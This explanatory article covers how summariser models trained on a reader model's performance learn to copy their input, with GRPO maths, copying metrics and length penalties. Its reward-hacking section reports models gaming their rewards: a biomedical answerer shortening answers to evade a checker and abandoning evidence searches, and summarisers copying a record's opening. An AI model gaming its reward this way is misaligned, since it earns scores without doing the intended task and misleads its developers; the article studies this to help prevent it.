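# Why Trained Summarisers Copy Their Input, and How Rewards and Checks Can Prevent It

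## How a summariser is trained on what its reader can do

A language model can learn to summarise from how well a second model performs using its summaries. *Neural Cheat Sheets* (2026), a research post by Applied Compute, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model this way. The model reads a fictional patient's medical record of some 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and writes notes on it. A second model then answers multiple-choice questions about the patient from the notes alone. This second model is frozen, meaning its weights never change, so any improvement in its answers has to come from the notes. Training makes the first model more likely to write notes that lead to better answers.

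The *summariser* is the model that writes the summary. The *reader* is the model, or in some uses the person, that gets the summary in place of the input. A *downstream reward* is a training score that depends on how well the reader does with the summary, not on the summary's form. Training on such a score can produce odd summaries. One of Applied Compute's lists a heart patient's diagnoses, drugs, operations and scan measurements in abbreviations and fragments, and the company likens the style to the single page of notes a student makes before an exam. The summary is short partly because the company added a separate penalty on length, and the questions the reader answers do not themselves reward brevity.

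### One training step

Many of these systems use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper by Shao and colleagues. A step starts with one input. The summariser writes several different summaries of it, which is possible because a language model picks each token partly at random. The reader takes the same test once per summary, and the share of questions it gets right becomes that summary's reward. GRPO then converts the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the $G$ summaries into *advantages*:

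$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage determines how strongly the step reinforces a summary. A summary that beats the group's average gets a positive weight and becomes more likely, while one below the average becomes less likely. Suppose five summaries of one record let the reader answer 12, 14, 14, 15 and 15 of 20 questions. The mean reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.055. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first summary an advantage of −1.83, the next two 0, and the last two 0.91 each.

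Every token in a summary gets the same advantage, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a single update does not distinguish the sentence that helped the reader from the padding around it. The textbook also points out that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, because the standard deviation is small when the rewards in a group hardly differ, which makes the advantages larger. If four summaries earn 14 right answers and a fifth earns 15, the fifth gets an advantage of 2, more than double the advantage for 15 right answers in the first example. A habit that occasionally gets the reader one more right answer can therefore affect training quite strongly. The formula uses only rewards, so a summary of 100 tokens and one of 2,000 get the same advantage if the reader does equally well with both.

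The standard version of GRPO also includes a *KL penalty*, which grows as the summariser's next-token probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the output near the starting model's ordinary language while training optimises for reward, and a coefficient, β, sets its strength. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of this family of methods, reports that many implementations drop the penalty by setting β to zero.

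### Language Bottleneck Models

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example of the loop, using school arithmetic instead of medicine. The summariser, called the encoder, reads a student's answer history and writes a short description of what the student knows. The reader, called the decoder, gets the description and another question, and predicts, yes or no, whether the student will answer it correctly.

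The main training run used simulated students. Each had mastered some of the four basic operations and could hold systematic misconceptions, such as forgetting to carry in addition or failing every multiplication that involves 9. The encoder, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, read 50 answered questions per student and wrote five candidate summaries. A frozen 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 made the predictions. The encoder was trained on 800 students and tested on another 200.

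In its general form, the reward can include the decoder's accuracy at reconstructing known answers, its accuracy on other questions, the length of the summary, and optional requirements such as a section on misconceptions. The training run used only the decoder's accuracy on 20 questions that the encoder had not seen, so the reward did not penalise length. Instead, summaries had a *budget*, or hard upper limit, of 128 tokens, and the encoder was also prompted to write concisely and stay under a stated number of words. Fifty questions with their answers do not fit into 128 tokens, so the encoder could not pass on the whole history.

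Training improved the measure it optimised. For students with three or more misconceptions, the decoder's accuracy rose from 74 to 82 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a baseline that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one student, a summary from early in training missed the trouble with 9s, and a late one described it. But across the test students, the rate at which summaries caught misconceptions did not change significantly, though catching them is one of the things a teacher would most want a summary to do.

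Even without the limit, the encoder might not have gained by copying. Before any training, Gemma 3 27B predicted 62 per cent of answers correctly when it read the raw history and 78 per cent when it read its own summary. The raw history did hold more information. Gemma's AUC, which measures how well a model ranks likely right answers above likely wrong ones, was 0.94 with the history and 0.85 with the summary, but Gemma was poor at turning that ranking into a yes or a no. GPT-4o predicted 85 per cent of answers correctly with the history and 80 per cent with its own summary, and a looser token limit narrowed that gap. The benefit of copying therefore depends on whether the reader can make good use of raw text.

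### Older signals, and why people moved on

Before downstream rewards, developers mostly taught summarisers by imitation. They trained the model to predict a reference summary of each long text, token by token. This method requires a reference for every text, and the model picks up any faults in the references.

Training on human preference doesn't use a fixed target. People compare summaries, and training favours the kind they prefer. The forum post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes OpenAI's 2020 system, which started from a model tuned on reference summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the final system's summaries to the references, though the references varied in quality, according to the post. But human judgements are expensive, and a new task usually needs a new round of them.

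Neither method measures whether a reader can use the summary to do a job. In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) argue that when summaries of hospital discharge notes are tuned for fluency, they routinely leave out the decisive evidence and keep plausible detail that predicts little. They train their summariser using the errors of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital or which drugs the patient will need. *DistillNote* (2025) applies the same idea to evaluation by grading clinical summaries on how much predictive signal they keep.

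The other advantage is that nobody has to write a reference summary. *CORE* (2025) trains a small model to condense retrieved documents for a larger one that answers questions. There is no training data containing ideal condensed versions of those documents, so the reward is whether the larger model answers correctly.

In practice, developers combine the signals. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues first train their summariser to imitate summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, because reinforcement learning from an unadapted model can be unstable. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty keeps the summariser close to that starting point. Their prompt asks for a concise summary, but their reward has no term for length.

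A downstream reward can also credit a summary with information it lacks, because the reader may guess the right answer. *MaxIM* (2026) addresses this by giving the reader 1 point for a right answer, deducting a third of a point for a wrong one, and giving 0 if it declines to answer for lack of evidence. With four options, a blind guess earns ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 points on average, the same as declining. This scoring does not correct for a reader that already knows the answer.

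### Where such summarisers are used

Summarisers are used on hospital notes and retrieved documents, but the busiest area is probably the memory of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and reacting to the results. An agent's history soon outgrows its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Compaction* replaces the older part of the history with a summary so that the agent can continue. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code both do this, and according to Applied Compute they use a fixed prompt with no special training for the summary.

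Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning instead of hand-written rules to decide what stays in an agent's working context. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains an agent to write its own summaries, using success on the final task as the reward. *RECAP* (2026) rewards summaries that leave the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. Because reference summaries of agent histories are scarce, rewarding what the agent does afterwards is the natural choice. Copying is also unusually harmful here, because a summary that reproduces the history frees no room for the agent to go on working.

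### Shortcut learning and reward hacking

Two concepts from machine learning describe what goes wrong when a summariser copies. The first is the shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging test conditions. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the pasture behind them, and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. On the training pictures, this rule gives the same answers as the intended one, so the classifier's accuracy there can't show which rule it has learned.

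*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not want. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a persistent case in a model that answers biomedical questions and earns reward from an automatic checker. The average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because fewer claims mean fewer contradictions for the checker to find. When the researchers penalised very short answers, the model stopped searching for evidence in 98 per cent of samples. A bonus for searching restored the searches, but answers shortened again, to 141 characters. In another variant, the model switched to Chinese until the prompt told it to answer in English.

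*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a summariser that writes profiles of users for a reader model that predicts their behaviour. Rewards based on the probability the reader assigned to the correct label were especially easy to hack. The profiles came to focus on users' activities, which affected that probability most, and used little from the other sources.

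A KL penalty does not reliably prevent any of this. The medical study argues that the penalty limits the size of each training step but doesn't change its direction. An anonymous blog post, *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, reported a similar result with a small summariser. Multiplying the KL weight by five kept the output readable for longer, but a judge still gave its faithfulness 2 out of 5. This was a single run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence.

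Shortcut learning and reward hacking have different causes. In shortcut learning, an easier rule fits the data or the score as well as the intended one does, and the failure appears when conditions change. Reward hacking happens when the reward itself reinforces behaviour nobody wanted, and anyone who reads the outputs can already see the failure during training.

Copying under a downstream reward fits both descriptions. It is a shortcut because the summariser can serve the reader without identifying what matters in the input. Copying scores as well as real selection when inputs are short or the answers are near the beginning. It fails when the input is longer than the budget and the answers are further down, much as the cow classifier fails on pictures of cows on a beach.

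Copying the input is reward hacking because it earns the reward by giving the reader the facts needed to answer correctly, but doesn't produce the short text the designers also wanted. If the reward ignores length, training reinforces a copy that helps the reader just as it would any other good summary. *SUMONE* (2026), a summariser for agent memory, includes a length penalty because rewarding only reconstruction of the history may favour overly long summaries. Applied Compute also used a length penalty, with a different reward from the question-answering one, but a summariser still copied the first 256 tokens of a patient record. Harder test inputs would expose this habit, but training will keep reinforcing it unless the reward changes.

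## Telling copying, extraction and compression apart

Applied Compute's summariser copied out the first 256 tokens of a patient record. The copied text was short and accurate, as good summaries are, so neither property explains what went wrong. It helps to distinguish between a summary's length, how much of its wording comes from the input, and whether it contains what the reader needs.

*Extraction* means assembling a summary from passages of the input, usually whole sentences. An *abstractive* summary may use words and phrases that are not in the input. *Copying* is the extent to which a summary repeats the input word for word. *Compression* means producing a clearly shorter text that keeps the information readers need for their tasks, in whatever words.

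Copying and compression vary independently. An editor who extracts the three sentences that matter from a forty-sentence article compresses it well while copying every word. A writer who rewords all forty sentences copies almost nothing but doesn't compress the article. A one-line abstract in new words compresses without copying. In *whole-input copying*, the summariser reproduces the entire input, so it compresses nothing. In *prefix copying*, it reproduces the opening until it reaches the length limit, which is harder to classify because the result is short.

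### Measuring length

The *length ratio* divides the length of the summary $S$ by the length of the input $A$:

$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

A ratio of 1 means no shortening. Papers report the same quantity in different ways. *Cmprsr* (2025), on a model that shortens prompts, uses this ratio and calls it the compression rate. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries, uses the inverse. *ConMax* (2026), on shortening a model's written reasoning, uses the relative reduction, or one minus the ratio. If a summariser cuts a 10,000-token record to 1,000 tokens, the three figures are 0.1, 10 and 0.9. Usage can even vary within a paper: *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025), on summarising job descriptions for a search system, defines the compression ratio as compressed length over original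 length but also refers to "89% compression", presumably meaning a ratio of 0.11.

An average length ratio depends on how tasks are weighted and can conceal large differences between them. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that shortens the files and command outputs a coding agent reads. Across 300 software repair tasks, its mean length ratio was 0.278 with every task counted equally, and 0.217 with tasks weighted by size, because the largest files shrank most. Individual tasks ranged from 0.009 to 0.935, so the model passed on one input almost whole despite the low average.

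### Measuring copied text

Grusky and colleagues' method for finding copied text is now standard. It goes through the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run of words starting there that also occurs somewhere in the input. If it finds one, it records the run as a fragment and jumps to the word after it. If not, it counts the word as new and moves on. With $F$ as the set of fragments and $|f|$ as the number of words in a fragment, two measures follow:

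$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in some fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with words outside any fragment counting as zero. In Grusky and colleagues' example, a ten-word summary with one fragment of three words and another of four has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5.

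A summary can have high coverage and still be unfaithful. *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows a headline from a model trained only to reuse words from the source: "german experts to grind to halt next year". In the source, a panel of experts predicts that German economic growth will grind to a halt. All eight words of the headline occur in the source, so coverage is 1. The fragments are "german", "experts", "to", "grind to" and "halt next year", and their squared lengths give a density of (1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9) / 8 = 2. The density is low because the model spliced together short fragments, which also produced the false claim.

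A 100-word summary copied as a single passage has a coverage of 1 and a density of 100² / 100 = 100. If the summary instead consists of twenty separate copied fragments of five words each, its coverage is still 1, but its density is 20 × 5² / 100 = 5.

Coverage also rises with the length of the input, because a long text contains most of the words any summary of it would use. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) reports that coverage in summaries of news events increased as more articles about an event were added, and that with large collections nearly every word of the summary appeared somewhere in the articles. Repetition is also common in ordinary text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular training corpus had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token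 stretch.

The *copy share* avoids this problem by ignoring short matches. It is the fraction of the summary's words that lie inside verbatim matches of at least $m$ words. One way to compute it is to keep only the long fragments:

$$\text{copy share} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F,\ |f| \ge m}|f|$$

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) set $m$ to 5 in *Copying Is Not Grounding* and count a sentence as copied if at least half its words lie in such matches. The right value of $m$ depends on the purpose. Song and colleagues mention a European copyright standard that protects runs of 11 words or more, so a publisher worried about liability might prefer 11.

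Another common measure is the share of new *n-grams*, or runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{new } n\text{-grams} = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } S \text{ that do not occur in } A}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } S}$$

One minus this figure is the share of copied n-grams, which some papers call the copy rate. For the single copied passage, the share of new n-grams is zero at every $n$. For the twenty spliced fragments, it depends on $n$, so a reported share means little unless $n is given too. If none of the joins occurs in the input, 19 of the 99 word pairs (19 per cent) and 57 of the 97 four-word runs (59 per cent) are new.

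The table gives the values for several possible summaries of a 1,000-word input.

| Summary | Length ratio | Coverage | Density | Copy share (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-word passage from the middle | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| The first 100 words | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Twenty separate 5-word fragments | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 words from the input, in a new order with no pair kept | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
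| The whole input | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A full-length paraphrase in which every other word matches | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Density cannot exceed the length of the summary, so a density of 100 means that a 100-word summary is one unbroken copy, but a 1,000-word summary is not. A well-chosen passage and a copied opening get identical values in every column. Telling them apart requires checking where the fragments come from or what the reader can do with them.

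None of these formulas measures whether the shortened text keeps the information the reader needs. To test that, developers can compare the reader's score on the shortened text with the *identity baseline*, its score on the full input. Shi and Chen made this comparison by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix software faults. It solved 122 of the 300 tasks with the full files and 109 with the shortened ones. It solved 30 tasks only with the full files and 17 only with the shortened ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but Shi and Chen point out that this does not show that compression leaves performance intact.

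### Summarisers with a built-in copying mechanism

Heavy copying is older than downstream rewards. In the mid-2010s, neural summarisers chose each word from a fixed vocabulary, so they could not write a name that was missing from it. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) shows how such a model summarised an article about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria. The model wrote a placeholder instead of his name, and it replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize", so the summary said that his administration would destabilise Nigeria's economy.

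Their solution, the *pointer-generator*, can also point to a position in the article and copy the word there. At each step, it computes two probabilities for every candidate word $w$. $V(w)$ is the probability of generating the word from the vocabulary. $C(w)$ is the probability of copying it, which adds up the model's attention weights on all the places where the word occurs in the article. The model then mixes the two:

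$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,V(w) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,C(w)$$

The model recalculates the mixing weight $p_{\text{gen}}$ at each step. It writes entirely from its vocabulary when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 1 and can only copy from the input when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.

This largely solved the problem with names, but the model copied far more than people do. It reproduced whole article sentences 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent in the human reference summaries. The average $p_{\text{gen}}$ reached 0.53 by the end of training but was only 0.17 when the model wrote summaries on its own. See and colleagues think the gap arises because the model is given the reference summary word by word during training but not afterwards. *Point-less* (Boutkan, 2019) suggests instead that the network learns to point early in training and keeps doing so, which leaves its ability to generate words undertrained.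 *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) also found that these networks end up copying from the article most of the time. The model was trained to imitate references that rarely copied whole sentences, so a model can learn to copy heavily without any reward for what a reader does.

*Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks* (Weber, Shekhar and colleagues, 2018) reduces copying without changing the trained model. When the model chooses among candidate summaries, the method penalises those whose average $p_{\text{gen}}$ is below a target of 0.4. The share of 25-word runs taken directly from the article fell from 28.7 to 3.9 per cent, but ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with the reference summary, also fell, from 38.8 to 36.2. Rewording can also introduce errors, as one of the paper's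 sample outputs shows. According to the article, photos of detainees won't become public right away, but the less extractive summary has a judge saying they "may have been made public right away". The standard summary copied its sentences and did not make this mistake.

Song and colleagues controlled copying during training instead. They divided the words of each reference headline into those that occur in the source sentence and those that don't, and varied how many of each the model learned to predict. A model trained to predict only words from the source took 99 per cent of its words from the source. This fell to 74 per cent as they added words that weren't in the source. Even the most extractive model took only about 20 per cent of its four-word runs from the source, because it picked out scattered words and joined them. In a test on 200 headlines, people rated the extractive version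 and the best abstractive version almost equally informative (2.85 and 2.84 out of 5), and the abstractive one slightly more truthful (2.87 against 2.79). Both did at least as well as the human headlines.

Song and colleagues' model had no pointer, which shows that a transformer, the design behind current language models, can learn to copy without a dedicated component. According to Godey and Artzi, pointers largely fell out of use as transformers took over. They revived the idea by adding a copying component to models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the models learned faster and retrieved information from long texts more accurately. They wanted to make copying easier because it is useful in many of a general language model's tasks.

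### Hard cases

A high length ratio is evidence of failure only when the input contains something the reader could do without. A two-line nursing note that records one change of medication may have no shorter adequate summary. Returning it unchanged is then correct, even though the length ratio and copy share are both 1. The job-search study allows for short inputs by penalising length only when a description exceeds a set number of tokens.

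Some text must stay verbatim in a summary. A coding agent edits a file by giving the exact text it wants to replace, so if a summariser renames a variable or rewords a function's first line, the edit fails. Drug doses such as "25 mg twice daily" can't be safely reworded either. Shi and Chen therefore trained Paritok-4B to select passages and delete the rest. On the 300 repair tasks, 96.2 per cent of the identifiers, file paths and numbers in its output already appeared in the input, though the output was only about a quarter as long. The model compresses by extraction, so its high rate of copying is deliberate.

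The amount Paritok-4B copies depends on the material. In its training examples, the copying rate was 99.3 per cent for program logs but 71.8 per cent for the agent's own reasoning, which the rules reduce to a single sentence. Shi and Chen filtered those examples to select short texts that copied the right things. They rejected any with a length ratio above 0.65, because their first limit of 0.85 had let weak compression through, and any that lost too many important strings.

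A count of copied identifiers can overstate how closely the output matches the source. Paritok-4B sometimes joins a function's opening lines into one. Every name still counts as copied, but an edit that depends on the original line breaks can fail.

Some researchers train models to copy more. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used coverage and density to select answers that quoted heavily from a supplied passage, and trained models to prefer them. On a test where the passage contradicts what a model has learned, the trained models were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, after training on only 365 examples. Because the task was to answer questions, not to shorten the passages, the result is evidence that quotation can keep a model faithful to its source, but not evidence about compression.

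**A near-copy with some words swapped.** Suppose a summariser copies a 100-word passage but replaces every fifth word with a synonym that isn't in the input. The longest copied run is now four words, so the copy share at $m = 5$ drops from 1 to 0 and density drops from 100 to 3.2, though anyone comparing the texts would recognise the passage. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their copy test. They also check for near-copies with ROUGE-L, using a threshold of 0.8. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The altered passage scores exactly 0.8, and replacing every fourth word instead would lower the score to 0.75, below the threshold. Swapping synonyms doesn't shorten a text, however, so if a summariser treats a whole input this way, the length ratio still reveals it.

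A summariser under strong pressure to be brief might develop abbreviations that its reader model can decode but people cannot. The copy share would be close to zero and the length ratio very low. Whether the text counts as compression depends on who reads it. It does if the model is the only reader and performs as well as it would with the full input, but not if a doctor has to use the same notes. A low copy share therefore does not prove that a summary is good.

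Copying the opening of a news article up to the length limit can produce a good summary, because journalists put the most important information first. In See and colleagues' tests, an article's first three sentences scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, while their best model scored 39.5. Grusky and colleagues note that many websites automatically use the first sentence or paragraph as the summary, and they removed such copies from their dataset. When they asked people to rate summaries, no system did better than the first three sentences.

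Important details can appear anywhere in a patient record. The first 256 tokens of a 10,000-token record have a length ratio of about 0.026, which looks like heavy compression, but a summariser that copies them has selected nothing. It would produce the same text whatever the rest of the record contained, and would miss a drug allergy on the last page. Copying the whole input also involves no selection, and it can seem successful because the reader answers well. In both cases, the summariser appears to have done its job without working out what to keep and what to leave out. A summary of 256 tokens copied verbatim from across the record would be good if it covered the allergy, the diagnoses and the current drugs.

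## Why a reward without a price on length favours copying

If a reward ignores length, a summariser can earn the highest available score by copying its whole input. No summary holds more information about the task than the input does, so a good enough reader does at least as well with a full copy as with anything shorter. For training to reinforce copying, the summariser must also sometimes write a full copy, because training can only reinforce what the summariser writes. Both parts of this argument rest on assumptions that may not hold in real systems.

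### Why no summary can beat the input

Let $A$ be the input, $S$ the summary and $T$ the right answer to a question about the input. The mutual information $I(T;A)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the answer. According to the *data processing inequality*, a summary cannot increase this amount:

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;A)$$

The inequality holds if the summariser works only from the input and from randomness that has nothing to do with the answer. To prove it, write what the input and the summary together reveal about the answer in two ways, where the bar means "given":

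$$I(T;A,S) = I(T;A) + I(T;S \mid A) = I(T;S) + I(T;A \mid S)$$

Someone who already has the input learns nothing more about the answer from the summary, so $I(T;S \mid A)$ is zero. That leaves $I(T;A) = I(T;S) + I(T;A \mid S)$. The last term is the information about the answer that the summary omits. It cannot be negative, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;A)$.

*MaxIM* applies the same inequality to a summariser that rewrites a running summary after every turn, seeing only its previous summary and the newest material. The information missing from the latest summary consists of what the last rewrite dropped and what was already missing. Under the paper's assumptions, the part already missing is never larger than the total loss one turn earlier. A summariser that copied everything forward would lose nothing at any turn.

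The inequality alone does not show that the copy scores highest, because more bits do not always mean more right answers. Suppose each question has four equally likely answers. A text that always narrows them down to two gives 1 bit of information and lets the reader get 50 per cent right. A text that reveals the answer 45 per cent of the time and gives no information otherwise averages only 0.9 bits, but lets the reader get 59 per cent right.

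An *ideal reader*, which makes the best possible use of any text it gets, never does worse with the whole input than with a summary of it, however the developers score its answers. If the summary would lead to better answers, the reader could write that summary itself from the input and answer from that alone.

A shorter text can still score as well as the copy if no question depends on what it leaves out, but this becomes less likely as the questions become more varied. If the summariser writes without knowing the questions, every omission risks lowering the score, and a reward that ignores length adds nothing for brevity to offset that risk.

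In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise passages for a frozen question-answering model, to simulate how children might learn language from being understood. They noted that the summariser could reproduce the entire passage without any knowledge of grammar or meaning, and introduced penalties partly for that reason.

They also tested their reader on altered passages from 17 question-answering datasets. The more of a passage they deleted, the worse the reader did, though removing only stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") lowered its accuracy only slightly. Only the right answer itself gave better results than the full passage, and a summariser cannot supply that if it hasn't seen the question. This reader was far from ideal, but its results on short passages largely fit the argument.

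### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a reader answers four-option questions about a 2,000-token input. The reader gets 90 per cent right with a full copy, 84 per cent with a 200-token note, and 25 per cent with an empty note, the same as guessing. If accuracy is the whole reward, the full copy scores 0.06 higher than the 200-token note.

Now subtract a *length price*, λ, multiplied by the length ratio. The ratio is 1 for the copy, 0.1 for the note and 0 for the empty note. The 200-token note beats the copy when

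$$0.84 - 0.1\lambda > 0.90 - \lambda, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.06}{0.9} \approx 0.067$$

The empty note gets a higher reward than the 200-token note when $0.25 > 0.84 - 0.1\lambda$, which is when λ is above 5.9. The table shows the reward at several values of λ.

| λ | Full copy | 200-token note | Empty note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.835 | 0.25 |
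| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −5.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The range from 0.067 to 5.9 is wide because the example has only three candidates, whereas a real summariser can write a text of any length. If the candidates also include a 1,000-token text that gives 89 per cent accuracy and a 50-token note that gives 70 per cent, the 1,000-token text beats the copy once λ exceeds 0.02. The 200-token note is then the best choice only when λ is between 0.125 and about 1.9. At λ = 0.1, the 200-token note still beats the copy, but the best choice is the 1,000-token text, which is half as long as the input.

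In general, a passage is worth including if it raises accuracy by more than λ times its share of the input's length. When λ is zero, any gain is enough.

The right length penalty also depends on the system. Stöpler and colleagues multiplied the reader's score by 1 − λ and subtracted λ times the length ratio, so their λ of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 in the example. That penalty leaves the 200-token note well ahead in the example, but it was too high in their experiment, where the reader's score fell below its starting level.

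### How easily a model learns to copy

Training can only reinforce a copy, or a near-copy, if the summariser writes one. Transformers have a simple mechanism for copying, the *induction head*. Godey and Artzi describe it as a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Repeating this step copies a whole passage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) shows one such head that appears to do very basic copying on a text that repeats the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. A summariser that has just written the first words of a patient record can therefore easily continue with the record's next words.

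*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings almost perfectly but sometimes fail badly on long runs of the same letter, writing far too many letters or stopping early. An induction head finds its place by matching what the model has just written against the input, and many places match in a long run of one letter. Patient records that repeat the same table every few hours might cause a milder version of this problem.

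Godey and Artzi found another limit on copying in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. The models saw a random sequence twice, so they could predict the second occurrence by copying the first. Their predictions got worse as the two occurrences got further apart, even when the text was no longer than the texts used in training. Ordinary prose should be easier to copy, since a model's knowledge of the language also helps it predict the next word.

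Small differences in per-token accuracy have a large effect on the chance of copying a long input perfectly. A model that copies each token correctly with probability 0.99 has about a 2-in-a-billion chance of reproducing 2,000 tokens without an error. At 0.999 the chance is 14 per cent, and at 0.9999 it is 82 per cent. But a reader would hardly notice one wrong word, so a near-perfect copy earns almost the same reward as a perfect one.

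Copying also avoids many of the false statements that rewording can introduce, such as the one about detainees' photos in Weber and colleagues' less extractive summary. If the reader answers questions about such facts, copying a sentence is safer for the summariser than rewording it.

Models already copy to some extent before reward training begins, and See and colleagues' summariser copied heavily without being rewarded for it. A current model asked for a concise note will seldom return the whole record, but it will often quote from it, and training can reinforce that habit.

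### How a small edge becomes a strong push

Suppose GRPO samples four summaries of the invented input, and the reader scores 0.84, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.78 with them, with the 0.90 coming from the copy. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 0.042, so the copy's advantage is 0.06 / 0.042, or about +1.41. The two average summaries get an advantage of zero, and the weakest gets −1.41. On a 50-question test, three more correct answers than with an average summary are enough to reinforce the copy this strongly.

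The size of the gap makes no difference here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the scores were 0.840, 0.840, 0.846 and 0.834, the copy's advantage would still be +1.41. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also considers a variant of GRPO without this division. In that variant, the copy's weight would be 0.06 in the first group and 0.006 in the second, so the copy would still spread, but more slowly.

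Scores within any single group are noisy. If the answers on a 50-question test were independent, the copy would outscore an average 84-per-cent note about 77 per cent of the time and score lower about 15 per cent of the time. But training averages over many groups, so even a small advantage adds up if it is consistent.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. They derive an equation for right and wrong answers, and the same algebra works for any two kinds of output. If a fraction $c$ of the summaries are copies, that fraction changes at the rate

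$$\dot{c} = \eta\,[c(1-c)]^2\,(f_{\text{copy}} - f_{\text{other}})$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $f$ is the average advantage of each kind of summary. If copies have the higher average advantage, their share grows. Because of the squared term, the share grows about 640 times faster when half the summaries are copies than when 1 per cent are, for the same difference in advantage. Copying can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

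The product $c(1-c)(f_{\text{copy}} - f_{\text{other}})$ is the covariance between being a copy and the advantage. At least in this simplified model, a trait spreads when summaries that have it tend to get higher advantages than the others in their group, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. If longer notes score better and also tend to contain more copied text, copying will spread along with length.

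The rewards for copies and other summaries have to be compared within groups. If a summariser copied only short, easy records, for which every summary scores 0.95, its copies would have a high average reward but no advantage, so training would not make copying more common. Someone who pooled the rewards from all records would find that copying correlates with high scores and might wrongly conclude that training favours it.

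The equation also treats copies and other summaries as separate types. A real network produces both with the same parameters, so reinforcing a copy of one record can change how the summariser handles other records.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. Apollo Research is mainly interested in misaligned traits, and reports verifying the framework across different training pipelines and models. Copying would be a convenient trait to study this way, because researchers can compute a copy share and an advantage for every summary they sample.

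If a short note and a copy score equally, training should favour the note. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of output are equally good, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over, and a model prompted to summarise usually starts with many more notes than copies. The argument that training favours copying therefore depends on the reader scoring copies higher than notes.

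Once copying becomes the most likely strategy, training may eliminate the alternatives. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all probability on a single strategy for each prompt. In their experiments with reasoning models, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. They did not study summarisers or prove that the surviving strategy would be copying, but their theorem suggests that good short notes could become too rare for training to recover.

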